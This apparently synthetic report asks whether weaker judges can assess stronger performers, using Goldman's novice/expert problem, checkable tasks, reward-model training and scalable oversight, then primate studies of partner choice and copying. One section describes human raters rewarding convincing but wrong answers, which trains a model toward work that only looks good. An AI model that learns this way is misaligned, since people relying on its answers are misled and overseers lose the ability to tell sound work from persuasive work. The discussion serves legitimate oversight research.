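# Can weaker agents recognize and track the competence of much stronger ones?

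## What it takes to judge someone more able than yourself

A patient with a leaking heart valve has seen two cardiologists, both with decades of experience. One wants to operate this year, while the other would wait and repeat the scan every six months. The patient has no medical training and a few weeks to decide. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem: a layperson has to choose between specialists who disagree, in a field where the layperson has no opinions or does not trust the ones they have.

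The same difficulty arises whenever a less able party has to judge a more able one, whether they are two monkeys, a juror and a forensic scientist, or an engineer and an AI system that writes better code. In this report, the weaker party is the *judge* and the stronger one is the *performer*. The *capability gap* is how far the performer's ability exceeds the judge's on a particular task. It varies by task, so a surgeon may be far more able than a bus driver at heart surgery but less able at driving a bus. The judge is trying to assess *competence*, the ability to succeed reliably at a set of related tasks. Reliability matters because a single success can be luck. Biologists use the word similarly. In *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) count picking out ripe fruit trees, finding birds' nests and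 opening hard nuts as parts of one foraging competence.

Doubts that anyone can judge a more able person go back at least to Plato. In *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a true doctor from a pretender. One would have to examine what the doctor says and does about health and disease, and that takes medical knowledge. So only another doctor could do it, much as craftsmen can usually recognise their fellows. If this were entirely right, people without medical training could do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

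### Four questions

Judging someone more able than yourself is hard partly because "can you tell how good they are?" covers several questions, and a judge may be able to answer one but not another.

The patient knows at once that both cardiologists understand hearts better than the patient does. Recognizing this is easy, but it doesn't show which cardiologist is better. Ranking two people who are both more able than oneself is a different task. Grundmann, in an essay also titled *Experts*, distinguishes the two: laypeople sometimes need to separate real experts from false ones, and sometimes need to know which of two real experts is better.

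A ranking still doesn't show how good the higher-ranked person is. Suppose the patient learns that the surgeon is the better doctor of the two. The surgeon could still be mediocre, or could be superb on valves but out of date on the drugs that would be the alternative to surgery. To know which questions to leave to the surgeon, the patient needs an estimate of how good the surgeon is, and at what.

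Abilities also change. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a renowned virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Anyone who correctly judged Duesberg early on and never revisited that judgment would have been badly misled. *Tracking* means keeping an estimate of competence accurate across tasks and over time, not just noticing once that somebody is better. Improvement may be even harder to follow than decline, at least for a judge who could not tell good from very good.

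### What a judge can go on

Plato's argument assumes that we can judge a doctor only by examining the medicine, but we can also look at outcomes. Goldman observes that laypeople may be unable to check a statement now but able to check it later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose an engine can hear whether it starts. Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of tens of thousands. But outcomes can mislead, since some patients recover untreated and a surgeon can keep a fine record by refusing hard cases. Grundmann adds that experts in history, mathematics or philosophy seldom make predictions that a layperson could see come true. A more basic problem for the valve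 patient is that the outcome comes after the decision.

A judge can also check the work directly against whatever they know. In an example from *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), someone who knows only that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a fake historian who uses one. The paper models this idea mathematically. The true answer is a point between −1 and 1. An expert knows it, a quack knows nothing, and both care only about being picked by the judge. The judge has an estimate of the answer that is off by no more than some margin, and can rule out any claim further from the estimate than that. If the margin is 0.2, a quack who guesses evenly across the range passes at most one time in five; if it is 0.5, the quack passes up to half the time. Anyone who fails the check is certainly a quack, but passing is only weak evidence of expertise, and it is weaker still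 when the judge knows less.

A weaker judge can compare stronger performers by watching them compete. If one cardiologist rebuts every point the other makes and the other never replies, Goldman thinks the patient has some reason to favour the first, even without understanding the medicine. Grundmann gives this almost no weight because a quack may debate as well as an expert, or better. That seems right when the speakers have practised with lay audiences. A contest with fixed rules, such as a race or a board game, is a safer test because nobody wins by sounding good. But it only ranks the contestants, and doesn't show how good the winner is at anything else.

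*Cues* are signs that tend to go with competence but are not competence, such as rank, age, fluency and confidence. A cue misleads when it is easier to produce than the ability it goes with. Goldman's example is a well-coached witness whose quick, smooth answers pass for mastery. Language models, AI programs that write text by predicting the next word, make fluency an even weaker cue. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that when such a model lacks the answer, the likeliest continuation is still fluent and confident-looking. Some cues count against a performer, such as a financial interest in the answer. Their absence is only weak evidence of competence, because plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject.

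Last, the judge can ask around. Whether a second opinion adds anything depends on how the second person came by it, and Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let *H* be the claim that operating is right, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two doctors each endorsing it. The strength of their joint support is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not-}H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not-}H)}$$

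Suppose the first doctor endorses operating 80 percent of the time when surgery is the right choice and 20 percent of the time when it is not. The first factor is then 4, and a patient who started at even odds should now be 80 percent confident. A second doctor who is equally good and works independently contributes another factor of 4, which raises the patient's confidence to 94 percent. If the second doctor instead agrees with the first nine times in ten, whether or not the first is right, the second factor is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, and the patient's confidence stays at 80 percent however many such doctors agree.

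Grundmann regards agreement among independent experts as a layperson's best guide, but recognizes that relying on it is circular, because the layperson must already know who the experts are. Grundmann's solution is that laypeople should trust science as an institution to pick people who are at least minimally competent, and withdraw that trust if they learn that the institution has broken its own standards.

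### Why checking can be easier than solving

On some tasks, direct checking nearly closes the gap in ability between judge and performer. To solve a sudoku, one fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. An adult can spend an evening on a hard one without solving it, but a child can check a finished grid by looking at each row, column and box and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged. Sudoku is therefore a *checkable task*, one whose result takes much less ability to verify than to produce. The child needs only the rules, not the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer as someone knows it independently of both judge and performer.

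Many other tasks are hard for a weaker judge to check. Someone who doesn't know Hungarian cannot check a translation from it. A security reviewer who finds a hole in a program can demonstrate it, but one who reports that there are none has nothing to show. The valve decision is as hard to check as any of these, because if the surgeon operates and the patient lives, nobody sees what would have happened if they had waited. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a suitable formal language, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader who can follow it.

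The sudoku is easy to check because everything needed for the check is on the page. The solver's only advantage is in searching for the solution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage of AI systems over people will probably lie less in computation than in learning facts about the world that people have not learned. If so, the sudoku makes judging a more able agent look easier than it will be, because a person can't tell whether an unfamiliar fact is true just by reading the page carefully.

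Even a perfect check gives a beginner and a champion the same mark if both complete the grid correctly. The level above which all performers look alike to a given judge or test is its *ceiling*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of tic-tac-toe, where two players who make no mistakes always tie, even if one is much more intelligent. A harder game would separate those two, but a harder test may not help when the limit is in the judge's own ability. A listener who cannot hear the difference between a good conservatory student and a great soloist will not hear it just because they play a more difficult piece.

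### Benefits, abilities and when to defer

Suppose a neighbour brings you fish every week. You might value the neighbour for the fish, or you might conclude that the neighbour is good at fishing. *Outcome-based assessment* is valuing a performer for the benefits received so far, without inferring any ability. *Competence-based assessment* is inferring from behaviour that the performer has an ability, and expecting it to show on other occasions or tasks. The two produce the same behaviour until the supply of fish stops. An experiment can therefore tell them apart by giving an animal a useful skill and then taking away the chance to use it.

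A judge who infers an ability must also decide which other tasks it applies to. O'Hearn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inference. A narrow inference covers only the observed task, so an animal that opened a palm nut is judged able to open palm nuts. A global inference treats skill at one task as skill at everything. A flexible inference extends to related tasks, such as other kinds of foraging, but not to fighting. People often make the global inference, a mistake known as the halo effect.

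A judge eventually has to decide whether to *defer*, which means acting on the performer's answer instead of their own. A judge can defer too much, by following a cardiologist on a question where the cardiologist is more likely to be wrong than the judge, or too little, by overruling sound advice after reading a few web pages. *Calibrated deference* is deferring only when the performer is more likely than the judge to be right on the question at hand, and always deferring then. Grundmann holds the stricter view that a layperson who has identified an expert should defer to all the expert's judgements in that field and set aside their own reasons. For laypeople who know little about the field, the two policies will usually lead to the same choice. They differ when the expert has a blind spot or a stake in the answer. Calibrated deference is harder in those cases because the judge needs to know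 the limits of the performer's ability and how good their own judgement is on that question, not just that the performer is better overall.

### Why training an AI system depends on a judge

Judging an AI system's answers is part of how developers build it. They first train a language model to predict text. The model then writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and further training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

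In the method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores go back to human raters. As Hanada explains it, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to assign each answer a number *r* so that the difference between two numbers predicts the raters' choice:

$$P(\text{raters prefer } y \text{ to } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

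A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to raters choosing the first answer 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 2 to 88 percent. The formula does not include whether either answer is true. If raters pick a convincing wrong answer over a correct but obscure one 73 percent of the time, the wrong answer earns a reward higher by 1, and training pushes the model towards more answers like it. Hanada writes that raters may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, and may reward a wrong one that only looks convincing. Raters who cannot tell good work from work that only looks good will train the model to produce the latter, even if neither they nor the developers intend it.

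Checkable tasks partly remove the need for an able judge. In mathematics and coding, developers often use a program that compares the model's answer with a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. For open-ended work, they have begun to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model scores one by one. The result then depends heavily on how well that model judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also finds that automatic checks are reliable but often unavailable for open-ended tasks. Without such checks, developers have to train on the judgment of a person or another model.

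*Scalable oversight* methods aim to let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer more computing resources and having several strong systems debate, and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. These methods remain mostly a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

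*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. People with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. The model has absorbed more research than any one doctor, along with a great deal that is outdated or debunked. The group is in the valve patient's position, except that they are also training their adviser. Clinicians assess the group's success only at the end. Bowman and colleagues call this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the amateurs and that of the experts. It lets researchers catch a judge's mistakes while somebody still knows the right answers. Once a system outperforms every available expert, evaluation has to rely on tasks that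 people can check without being able to do them, and on predictions whose outcomes are known.

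## Chimpanzees choosing whom to work with and whom to copy

Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, defend territory together and learn partly by watching each other, so a chimpanzee would benefit from knowing what each companion is good at. Field observers had long seen chimpanzees favour certain partners, but friendship could explain that just as well as skill could. In 2006 Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello published the first experiment to test whether chimpanzees can learn who is the better partner for a task, remember this, and choose that partner later.

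### A rope with two ends

The experiment took place at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. Two dishes of food sat on a platform outside a testing room, out of reach. A rope ran through two metal loops on the platform, and both its ends lay inside the room. Pulling both ends at once drew the platform in, but pulling only one drew the rope out of the loops, and then nobody could get the food.

Melis, Hare and Tomasello first checked that eight chimpanzees knew when they needed help. Another chimpanzee waited in the next room, behind a sliding door locked with a wooden peg that only the subject could remove. One animal could pull both ends of the rope when they were 55 centimetres apart, but not when they were 3 metres apart. By the second session, the chimpanzees opened the door in 97 percent of the trials that required two animals and 30 percent of those that one could do alone.

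Six of the eight chimpanzees then had to choose between two partners, each behind its own door. In earlier trials with other animals, one of the two partners had been far more successful at the rope task. None of the six had worked on the task with either partner. Each chimpanzee made six choices in a first session and six more on a later day.

In the first session the chimpanzees showed no preference, and five of the six began by letting in the worse partner. On the later day they chose the better partner in 30 of the 34 trials in which they let anyone in. Five of the six chose the better partner on that day's first trial, so they had remembered something from the earlier session.

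The subjects' experience with the two partners seems to explain why their choices changed between sessions. Those that had done best with the better partner, compared with the weaker one, also chose it most. The partners also differed in size, age and rank, and the better one spent more time sitting at its door and shaking it. Any of these differences could have attracted the subjects, but they would have done so in the first session too, since the partners were no bigger or older in the second session and behaved much the same at the door.

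### Staying after success, shifting after failure

The researchers then compared each choice with the result of the one before. In about 74 percent of cases, the chimpanzee had either stayed with a partner after getting the food or switched after losing it, a policy psychologists call *win-stay, lose-shift*. One chimpanzee followed it 91 percent of the time, but two of the six did so only about 55 percent of the time, hardly more than if they had ignored the last result.

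The policy leads to the better partner because the worse one fails more often, and every failure sends the chimpanzee to the other door. Suppose that attempts with partner A succeed with probability $p_A$ and attempts with partner B with probability $p_B$, and let $s$ be the share of trials spent with A. The chimpanzee leaves A only after a failure, so moves from A to B happen in a fraction $s(1-p_A)$ of all trials. Moves from B to A happen in a fraction $(1-s)(1-p_B)$. Over many trials the two must be equal, because the chimpanzee cannot leave A twice without going back in between. This gives

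$$s=\frac{1-p_B}{(1-p_A)+(1-p_B)}$$

Suppose a chimpanzee stays with a partner after a success and switches after a failure. If partner A succeeds nine times in ten and partner B four times in ten, the chimpanzee ends up spending 86 percent of its trials with A. It only has to remember whom it chose last and whether food followed. It doesn't need to know that A is good at pulling ropes, and the same policy would work just as well for choosing between two vending machines.

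The formula also shows that the policy barely favors the better partner when a task is very hard. If A succeeds 20 percent of the time and B 10 percent, A is twice as successful, but the chimpanzee spends only 53 percent of its trials with A. If neither partner ever fails, the chimpanzee stays for good with whichever it tried first, even if one of them could manage much harder tasks. Perfect players reach the same kind of ceiling in tic-tac-toe. The policy works better when a partner's performance changes, because if A gets worse, A's next failure sends the chimpanzee to B. So an animal can keep up with which of two partners is currently more useful without estimating how good either of them is.

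In *Social evaluation of skilfulness in Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) and brown capuchins*, Hirel, Marziliano and colleagues (2026) suggest that the chimpanzees in the rope experiment chose partners based on the outcome of the previous trial and did not evaluate the partners' skill. However, the researchers found no sign of the same strategy in monkeys choosing between two people.

The chimpanzees may have blamed their partners for losing the food. Every failed attempt in the first session was the partner's fault, because it either pulled too early or never came in, and the weaker partner made more of these mistakes. The subjects had learned the rope task themselves, so they may have been able to recognise a badly timed pull. A chimpanzee that blamed its partner would be partway to judging competence. But it would choose the same partner as a chimpanzee that only kept track of the food,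 so the choices don't distinguish the two explanations.

An experiment would separate the two if it removed the chance to use the skill, or if it had the animal choose between performers it had watched but never benefited from. O'Hearn and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of how animals attribute skill, by Keupp and Herrmann in 2024. By their account, captive chimpanzees choosing a collaborator relied on behaviour matching, the narrow kind of competence-based inference. A chimpanzee can make such an inference from watching alone, before it has gained or lost anything, so this goes beyond win-stay, lose-shift. But it gives the chimpanzee no reason to expect a good rope-puller to be good at anything else.

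### Whom to copy

A chimpanzee that picks a poor partner loses some food and can pick again. A poor choice of whom to copy is harder to correct from results, because the observer has to decide whose method to try before it has any results of its own. It may have to rely on cues instead.

Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010), in *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, tested this with two groups at the Yerkes primate centre near Atlanta. In each group they trained two females to collect plastic tokens and exchange them for food, one by posting them into a spotted container and the other by posting them into a striped one 10 metres away. The rest of the group could watch both females over ten days. Both gave the same number of demonstrations, 33 each in one group and 46 each in the other. The two containers were equally easy to use and brought equal rewards.

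One model in each group, model A, was older and among the highest-ranking females, and she had successfully introduced new behaviours to the group several times. Model B was younger, ranked near the bottom and had never introduced anything. When the other chimpanzees got tokens of their own, they put significantly more of them into model A's container. The researchers swapped the containers between the groups, so a liking for spots or stripes can't explain this. The observers also kept about the same distance from both models, so sitting closer to model A can't explain it either, and it is less likely that they followed her out of fear.

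Since neither method was better, the chimpanzees must have been responding to something about the models. But rank, age and past record all favoured model A, and the experiment compared only a model high on all three with one low on all three. The observers may have remembered that model A's earlier ideas had worked, which would be close to judging competence. They may equally have followed her because of her rank or age. Age alone is a plausible cue, since *Public Information Use in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Children (Homo sapiens)* cites earlier work in which chimpanzees attended selectively to the feeding behaviour of animals their own age or older. Horner and colleagues say that further experiments would have to separate these cues.

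Horner and colleagues also used only two pairs of models, so a personal quirk of either high-ranking female could have contributed to the result. Melis, Hare and Tomasello used a single pair of partners for all six subjects, but they had evidence that Horner and colleagues lacked, a change in preference between sessions. Horner and colleagues' observers could also watch each other once the test began, so some may have copied another observer. Hirel and colleagues overstate the result when they list the study among those in which primates copied the most skilful member of their group, because the two models were equally good at the task the others copied.

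How well rank can serve as a cue to competence depends on what the rank is based on. Vermande and Sterck (2020), in *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, distinguish dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which others freely grant to those who excel at something they value. A chimpanzee that wins fights has shown that it is good at fighting, but not that it knows a good way to open a nut. Horner and colleagues suggest that one reason rank and useful behavior might go together in the wild is that older, high-ranking animals may have access to better food, so whatever they are doing tends to bring greater rewards. An observer that copied them would then often do well without assessing anybody's technique.

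### When rank and skill come apart

Kendal, Hopper and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees copy dominant and knowledgeable individuals*, gave four captive groups a new device from which they had to extract food. They used statistical models of who copied whom to isolate four biases operating at the same time, including tendencies to copy high-ranking animals and to copy knowledgeable ones. This is better evidence than the token experiment that rank itself matters, because rank and past success could not vary separately in that experiment.

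Chimpanzees also copy dominant animals when skill hardly matters. In some groups, two animals clasp hands while grooming, and each group prefers its own style. *Biased cultural transmission of a social custom in chimpanzees* reports that both the majority's style and the style of dominant animals influenced which style individuals adopted. Since no style brings more food, a chimpanzee that copies a dominant animal's may just be fitting in, and some of the copying in food experiments could have the same motive.

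The findings are different for capuchins, which are small South American monkeys. Some capuchins crack nuts with stones, and in 2005 Ottoni, de Resende and Izar recorded which nutcrackers other group members watched. Better nutcrackers drew more observers. Being watched had no significant link to rank or age, so the most obvious alternative cues don't explain the preference in this group.

But a monkey could watch the best nutcracker without recognizing its skill. A monkey that sits beside a good nutcracker finds more scraps, and Ottoni and colleagues thought this alone could account for the preference. The monkey could learn where the scraps are just as the chimpanzees may have learned which door led to food, and it would still end up in a good place to learn nutcracking. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* describes wild chimpanzees looking closely at a wide range of everyday activities,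 including feeding and grooming, and at many different companions from an early age. The researchers conclude that this watching serves to gather information but may have other functions. So counting who watches whom is not enough to show that the watchers have picked out the best performer.

The evidence on capuchins and rank is mixed. In *Observer choices during experimental foraging tasks in brown capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Dindo, Leimgruber and colleagues (2011) placed a monkey between a high-ranking and a low-ranking female who each demonstrated a foraging task. The monkeys showed no bias towards the high-ranking female in whom they watched or what they learned. Neuroscience News, in *Social Tolerance Fuels Learning in Wild Capuchin Monkeys*, reports that inexperienced wild capuchins often watched successful males work a puzzle box, and treats this as a sign that social hierarchy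 shapes learning. Those males had both success and status, so, as with model A, we can't tell which of the two drew the observers.

The wild capuchins were also more likely to learn from grooming partners and from individuals that tolerated them nearby. A monkey can only study those that let it come close, so even one that judges skill well may be unable to learn from the most skilful member of its group.

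To test directly whether rank outweighs payoff, researchers could have a low-ranking animal demonstrate a method that yields five peanuts and a high-ranking animal demonstrate one that yields a single peanut, then see which method observers choose. Horner and colleagues deliberately kept the payoffs equal, and the capuchin studies relied on existing differences in either skill or rank. So none of these studies shows how much food a chimpanzee or a monkey would give up to follow a higher-ranking animal.

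By copying dominant animals, chimpanzees may overlook some of those with the most to teach them. Horner and colleagues cite evidence that low-ranking animals make most of the innovations, probably because they need ways around competition from stronger companions. At Mahale in Tanzania, observers recorded 32 new behaviours over more than four decades, and most of them never spread. Immigrants may also bring useful techniques from their old community, but they too usually rank low. *Chimpanzees copy dominant and knowledgeable individuals* argues that a habit of copying dominants may help to explain why neighbouring communities keep different customs even when knowledgeable migrants move between them. The field records alone can't establish that this habit stops innovations from spreading, though, because a new behaviour may also die out if it is useless or if no other chimpanzee sees it.

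### Using a skill the group lacks

Chimpanzees can nevertheless learn from a more able companion something they had failed to work out alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues put a puzzle box in each of two forested enclosures at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch one of about 75 wooden balls lying around the box, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer close.

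In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees learned to work the box. They were interested in it, since each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts inside. The boxes stayed for another eight months under looser supervision, and nobody found a ball inside one. The researchers then separately trained one middle- or high-ranking female from each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. Over the following two months of test sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned to work the box.

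All 14 had been within 1.5 metres of a successful animal at least nine times before their own first success. The more successes chimpanzees had seen, the sooner they began to handle the box, and the sooner they solved it once they had begun. By the researchers' most cautious estimate, an average female who had seen ten successes would solve it at least 5.6 times as fast as one who had seen none. A chimpanzee named Rachel learned after nine observations, but another, Renate, never succeeded despite 406.

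A chimpanzee that had no idea how to work the box could still tell when another had succeeded, because peanuts came out. It also didn't have to compare experts, because each group had only one at first. Recognizing that somebody can do what you can't may be much easier than the choices in the copying experiments. The learners may also have picked up less than the full technique, since the results don't settle whether they copied the sequence of actions or mainly learned which objects mattered and where to use them. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen stresses that this is only one study and that chimpanzees are much less inclined than people to learn from others.

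The chimpanzees at Chimfunshi had no working method of their own to give up, but Horner and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments by saying that chimpanzees who have learned one successful solution are unlikely to switch to another, even a more efficient one. Van Leeuwen and Call (2016), in *Conservatism and “copy-if-better” in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, point out that animals should prefer to learn from others when learning alone is difficult or risky. A chimpanzee that can already get the food has done that learning, and trying an unfamiliar method could mean going without food for a while. The phrase “copy-if-better” in the title suggests that a better method can overcome this reluctance.

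A rule of staying after success and switching after failure would have the same effect. It helps a chimpanzee abandon a partner who keeps losing the food, because each loss is a reason to try the other door. But a chimpanzee following this rule would also keep a method that brings in one peanut every time, even if the animal beside it was getting five.

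## Baboons and a groupmate who alone can open the food box

O'Hearn and colleagues tested what happens when a skilled animal loses the chance to use its skill, which never happened in the rope experiment. In each of three groups of Guinea baboons, they made one male the only animal that could open a food box, and later took the box away.

Guinea baboons suit the experiment because rank and kinship have little influence on their relationships, so if they suddenly take an interest in one male, his rank is unlikely to be the reason. They also feed close together with few fights, so others can eat the food one animal obtains. A breeding male lives with one or more females and their young in a *unit*. Several units form a *party*, in which males have lasting bonds with each other. The researchers studied a group of 47 at Nuremberg Zoo and two wild parties in Senegal.

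### Giving one male a skill

The researchers trained one to three males in each group to pull the lever on the box, then picked one as the *specialist*. They locked the lever whenever another baboon tried the box. The researchers therefore created the specialist's advantage over the other trained males, but the group could see only that the lever worked for him.

In the wild, the researchers brought out the box once a day for 15 days. They also watched the specialist for 12 days before and 12 days after. Each of the first nine pulls released about 100 grams of peanuts. The tenth released the remaining 1.3 kilograms in a heap, and others could eat from it after the specialist had left. At the zoo, each of the three phases lasted ten working days. The researchers recorded grooming and fights only when the box was not out, so the results exclude any grooming of the specialist while peanuts were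 in sight.

The days after the box had gone were the important ones. Suppose a female keeps a running value *V* for the male and adjusts it each day according to the food *R* that he brought her:

$$V_{\text{new}}=V_{\text{old}}+a\,(R-V_{\text{old}})$$

If *a* is 0.2, *V* climbs towards *R* while the box is there. Once the box is gone, *R* is zero and *V* falls by a fifth each day, which psychologists call *extinction*. After 12 days, only 7 percent is left. If she instead remembers how often he succeeds, and he has opened the box on all 150 tries, that record stays the same while there is no box. So an interest in the food should fade after the box is gone, while an interest in his skill should last, at least until he fails at something.

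### The females competed, then stopped

The researchers followed the three specialists for 554 hours. Ninety-three baboons were nearby when a specialist opened the box and 43 of them ate from it, but only 13 regularly groomed the specialists, all of them females in the specialists' own units. In the statistical model, an extra hour of eating from the box was associated with a female grooming her male for 17.7 percent of the time the researchers watched him, up from 1.6 percent.

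The females also fought more. In the two wild parties, a similar increase in eating went with a rise in the fights a female started near the specialist, from 0.11 to 0.39 an hour. Three in five of these attacks were on other females in the same unit. The researchers had not planned to count fights, but they noticed more of them at the zoo and added the measure before going to Senegal. The result is more convincing because they got the idea from one group and tested it on two others.

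Both grooming and fighting returned to their earlier levels within two weeks of the box's removal. They fell fastest among the females that had eaten most, which is unsurprising because both had risen most among those females.

The females directed their extra grooming at the specialist in particular. Well-fed baboons might have more time to groom everybody, so the researchers checked 64 wild adults and found practically no correlation between how much an animal ate from the box and how much it groomed others.

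However, one or two favoured females in each unit produced most of the effect. They were already the male's closest companions, and they groomed, fought and ate far more than the rest. In one wild party, the favoured female ate from the box for almost three and a half hours, and the next female in her unit for about 45 minutes. When the researchers left out particular females, the pattern remained but became much weaker. It's also unclear how much of the grooming was a response to food, because grooming could bring food too. O'Hearn and colleagues think that females groomed the male to secure first place beside him, which then gave them better access to the peanuts.

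No specialist gained a new grooming partner. The females that changed their behavior were already living with the male, so the title of the German Primate Center's press release on the experiment, *Strategic mate choice* (2025), is misleading. The release also begins by saying that baboons know each other's skills, but later explains that the females seem to have responded to short-term benefits.

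### The males ate and changed nothing

Baboons from outside the specialist's unit, mostly adult males of his party, did 42 percent of the eating. One wild male ate for longer than any female in his party, yet groomed the specialist for less than four minutes over the whole experiment. The males didn't approach the specialist more often either. If a baboon's treatment of a provider depended only on the benefits it received, these males should have changed their behavior as much as the females did.

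O'Hearn and colleagues suggest that the males' existing bonds gave them a place at the food, so they only had to notice when there were peanuts on the ground and didn't need to keep track of who had put them there. But a male could know who opened the box and still have no reason to groom him. The same problem affects every experiment that uses grooming to measure recognition of competence, because grooming depends on what the judge wants from the performer as well as on what it believes about the performer's ability.

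### A skill with nothing to use it on

O'Hearn and colleagues conclude that the females probably made an outcome-based assessment. They concede a rival explanation, which is that the females credited the male with a skill, but only at working that box. The food a female can expect from him is roughly

$$P(\text{box appears})\times P(\text{he opens it}\mid \text{box appears})\times \text{her share}$$

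Taking the box away reduces the first factor to zero, so the product is zero whatever she believes about the second. She could remember that he pulled the lever flawlessly and still stop grooming him, because there is no longer a box for him to open.

The fading interest is therefore evidence only against the broader kinds of competence-based assessment. Behaviour matching, the narrow kind, predicts the same fading as an interest in food does. If the females had made a global inference, they would also have expected the male to win fights, so he should have remained valuable to them after the box was gone. Psychologists call the flexible kind *trait-based reasoning*. *Selective Cooperation in Early Childhood* gives the example of moving a heavy wardrobe, where people would prefer a strong helper, although strength is irrelevant to whether someone can teach a child new words. According to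 O'Hearn and colleagues, children as young as four combine global judgements with trait-based reasoning.

O'Hearn and colleagues say that their results clearly refute the global kind in these baboons. That is reasonable if a female grooms a male more when she thinks he is generally able, and these females did compete over their male once he became more useful. The evidence against the flexible kind is weaker. A female would gain little from deciding that her male was a good forager unless his ordinary foraging also fed her, and it doesn't normally leave much food for others. She may also have watched him forage for years before the box arrived, so a few weeks of lever-pulling might not have changed her opinion much.

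### Monkeys that provided for their groups

Two earlier experiments also made a single monkey the provider, and both found a wider response than the baboons gave. Stammbach (1988), in *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, studied a captive colony of long-tailed macaques. All of them could get food by pulling one lever. Stammbach then trained eight low-ranking animals, one after another, to pull three levers in the right order, which the others in their subgroup could not do. Unlike the baboon specialist, these animals had a skill their companions lacked.

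At first, high-ranking macaques chased the specialist away from the food. Over successive trials they began to hold back, and the specialist soon tolerated them sitting nearby. Some followed the specialist towards the levers or got there first, so they evidently expected what would happen next. The macaques also groomed specialists more and stayed closer to them, including during a second part of each trial, when the apparatus gave no food. Stammbach concluded that monkeys know about the capabilities and skills of others.

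These results can be explained without assuming that the macaques understood the specialist's skill. Only 7 of the 55 relationships between a specialist and another macaque showed all the changes Stammbach had predicted. When grooming or closeness increased, the increase usually matched how much food the animal had gained, which O'Hearn and colleagues take as a sign of outcome-based assessment. Grooming while the apparatus was off is a weak test of lasting interest, because the macaques had just eaten and the apparatus would soon work again. Walking ahead of the specialist is better evidence that they knew something about it, but they needed to know only that food appears when this animal reaches the levers.

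Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, gave one low-ranking female in each of two groups of wild vervet monkeys the power to open a container of food for everyone. Yong (2009), in *Monkeynomics*, writes that the container held five pieces of apple, which the group could see through a mesh. When the female touched the lid, a researcher released it by remote control. Before this, she had groomed others much more than they groomed her, but the imbalance then reversed.

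The researchers then trained a second low-ranking female in each group to open another container. The second female received more grooming, and the first lost part of what she had gained. On the web page *Vervet monkeys*, co-author Ronald Noë says she lost about half of that gain. *Monkey economy works* (2009), a press release from the Dutch research funder NWO, reports that the others groomed her half as often as before, which is a larger drop. If her ratio of grooming received to grooming given had risen from 1 to 3, losing half the gain would leave it at 2, while halving the ratio would leave it at 1.5.

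The first female's ability had not changed. Fruteau and colleagues explain her loss by supply and demand, since the group now had somebody else to turn to. A vervet that had judged her skill correctly would have no reason to change its opinion, but could still groom her less because she was no longer the only provider. A simpler explanation is that the others were responding only to how much apple they got from her. Yong reports that the researchers divided the apple between the two containers, so each female now provided less food than the first had provided alone. That alone might have lowered her value by about the same amount. A second container with its own five pieces would have shown whether competition matters when the first female provides as much as before.

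The vervets also had to learn when a provider would open the container. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* reports that trained females would not open it while higher-ranking animals were nearby, and that those animals learned one by one to stay about 10 metres away. They had learned about a provider's willingness, which those judging her often need to know as well as her ability.

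In a more recent experiment with captive rhesus macaques, *What you have, not who you know*, Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024) taught a middle-ranking female to pull a lever when a light flashed. The lever did nothing, and an observer then opened the food box by remote control. The group still treated her as important. The grooming she received minus the grooming she gave rose from 4 to 18, and aggression towards her rose from 10 incidents to 36. Only 2 of 22 grooming bouts fell within an hour of the box opening, so the others were not simply grooming her in exchange for each meal. But there was only one provider, and the experiment had no follow-up period after the box was removed. Her companions were responding to a skill she did not have, and they could not have discovered this from the food.

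### What a better test would need

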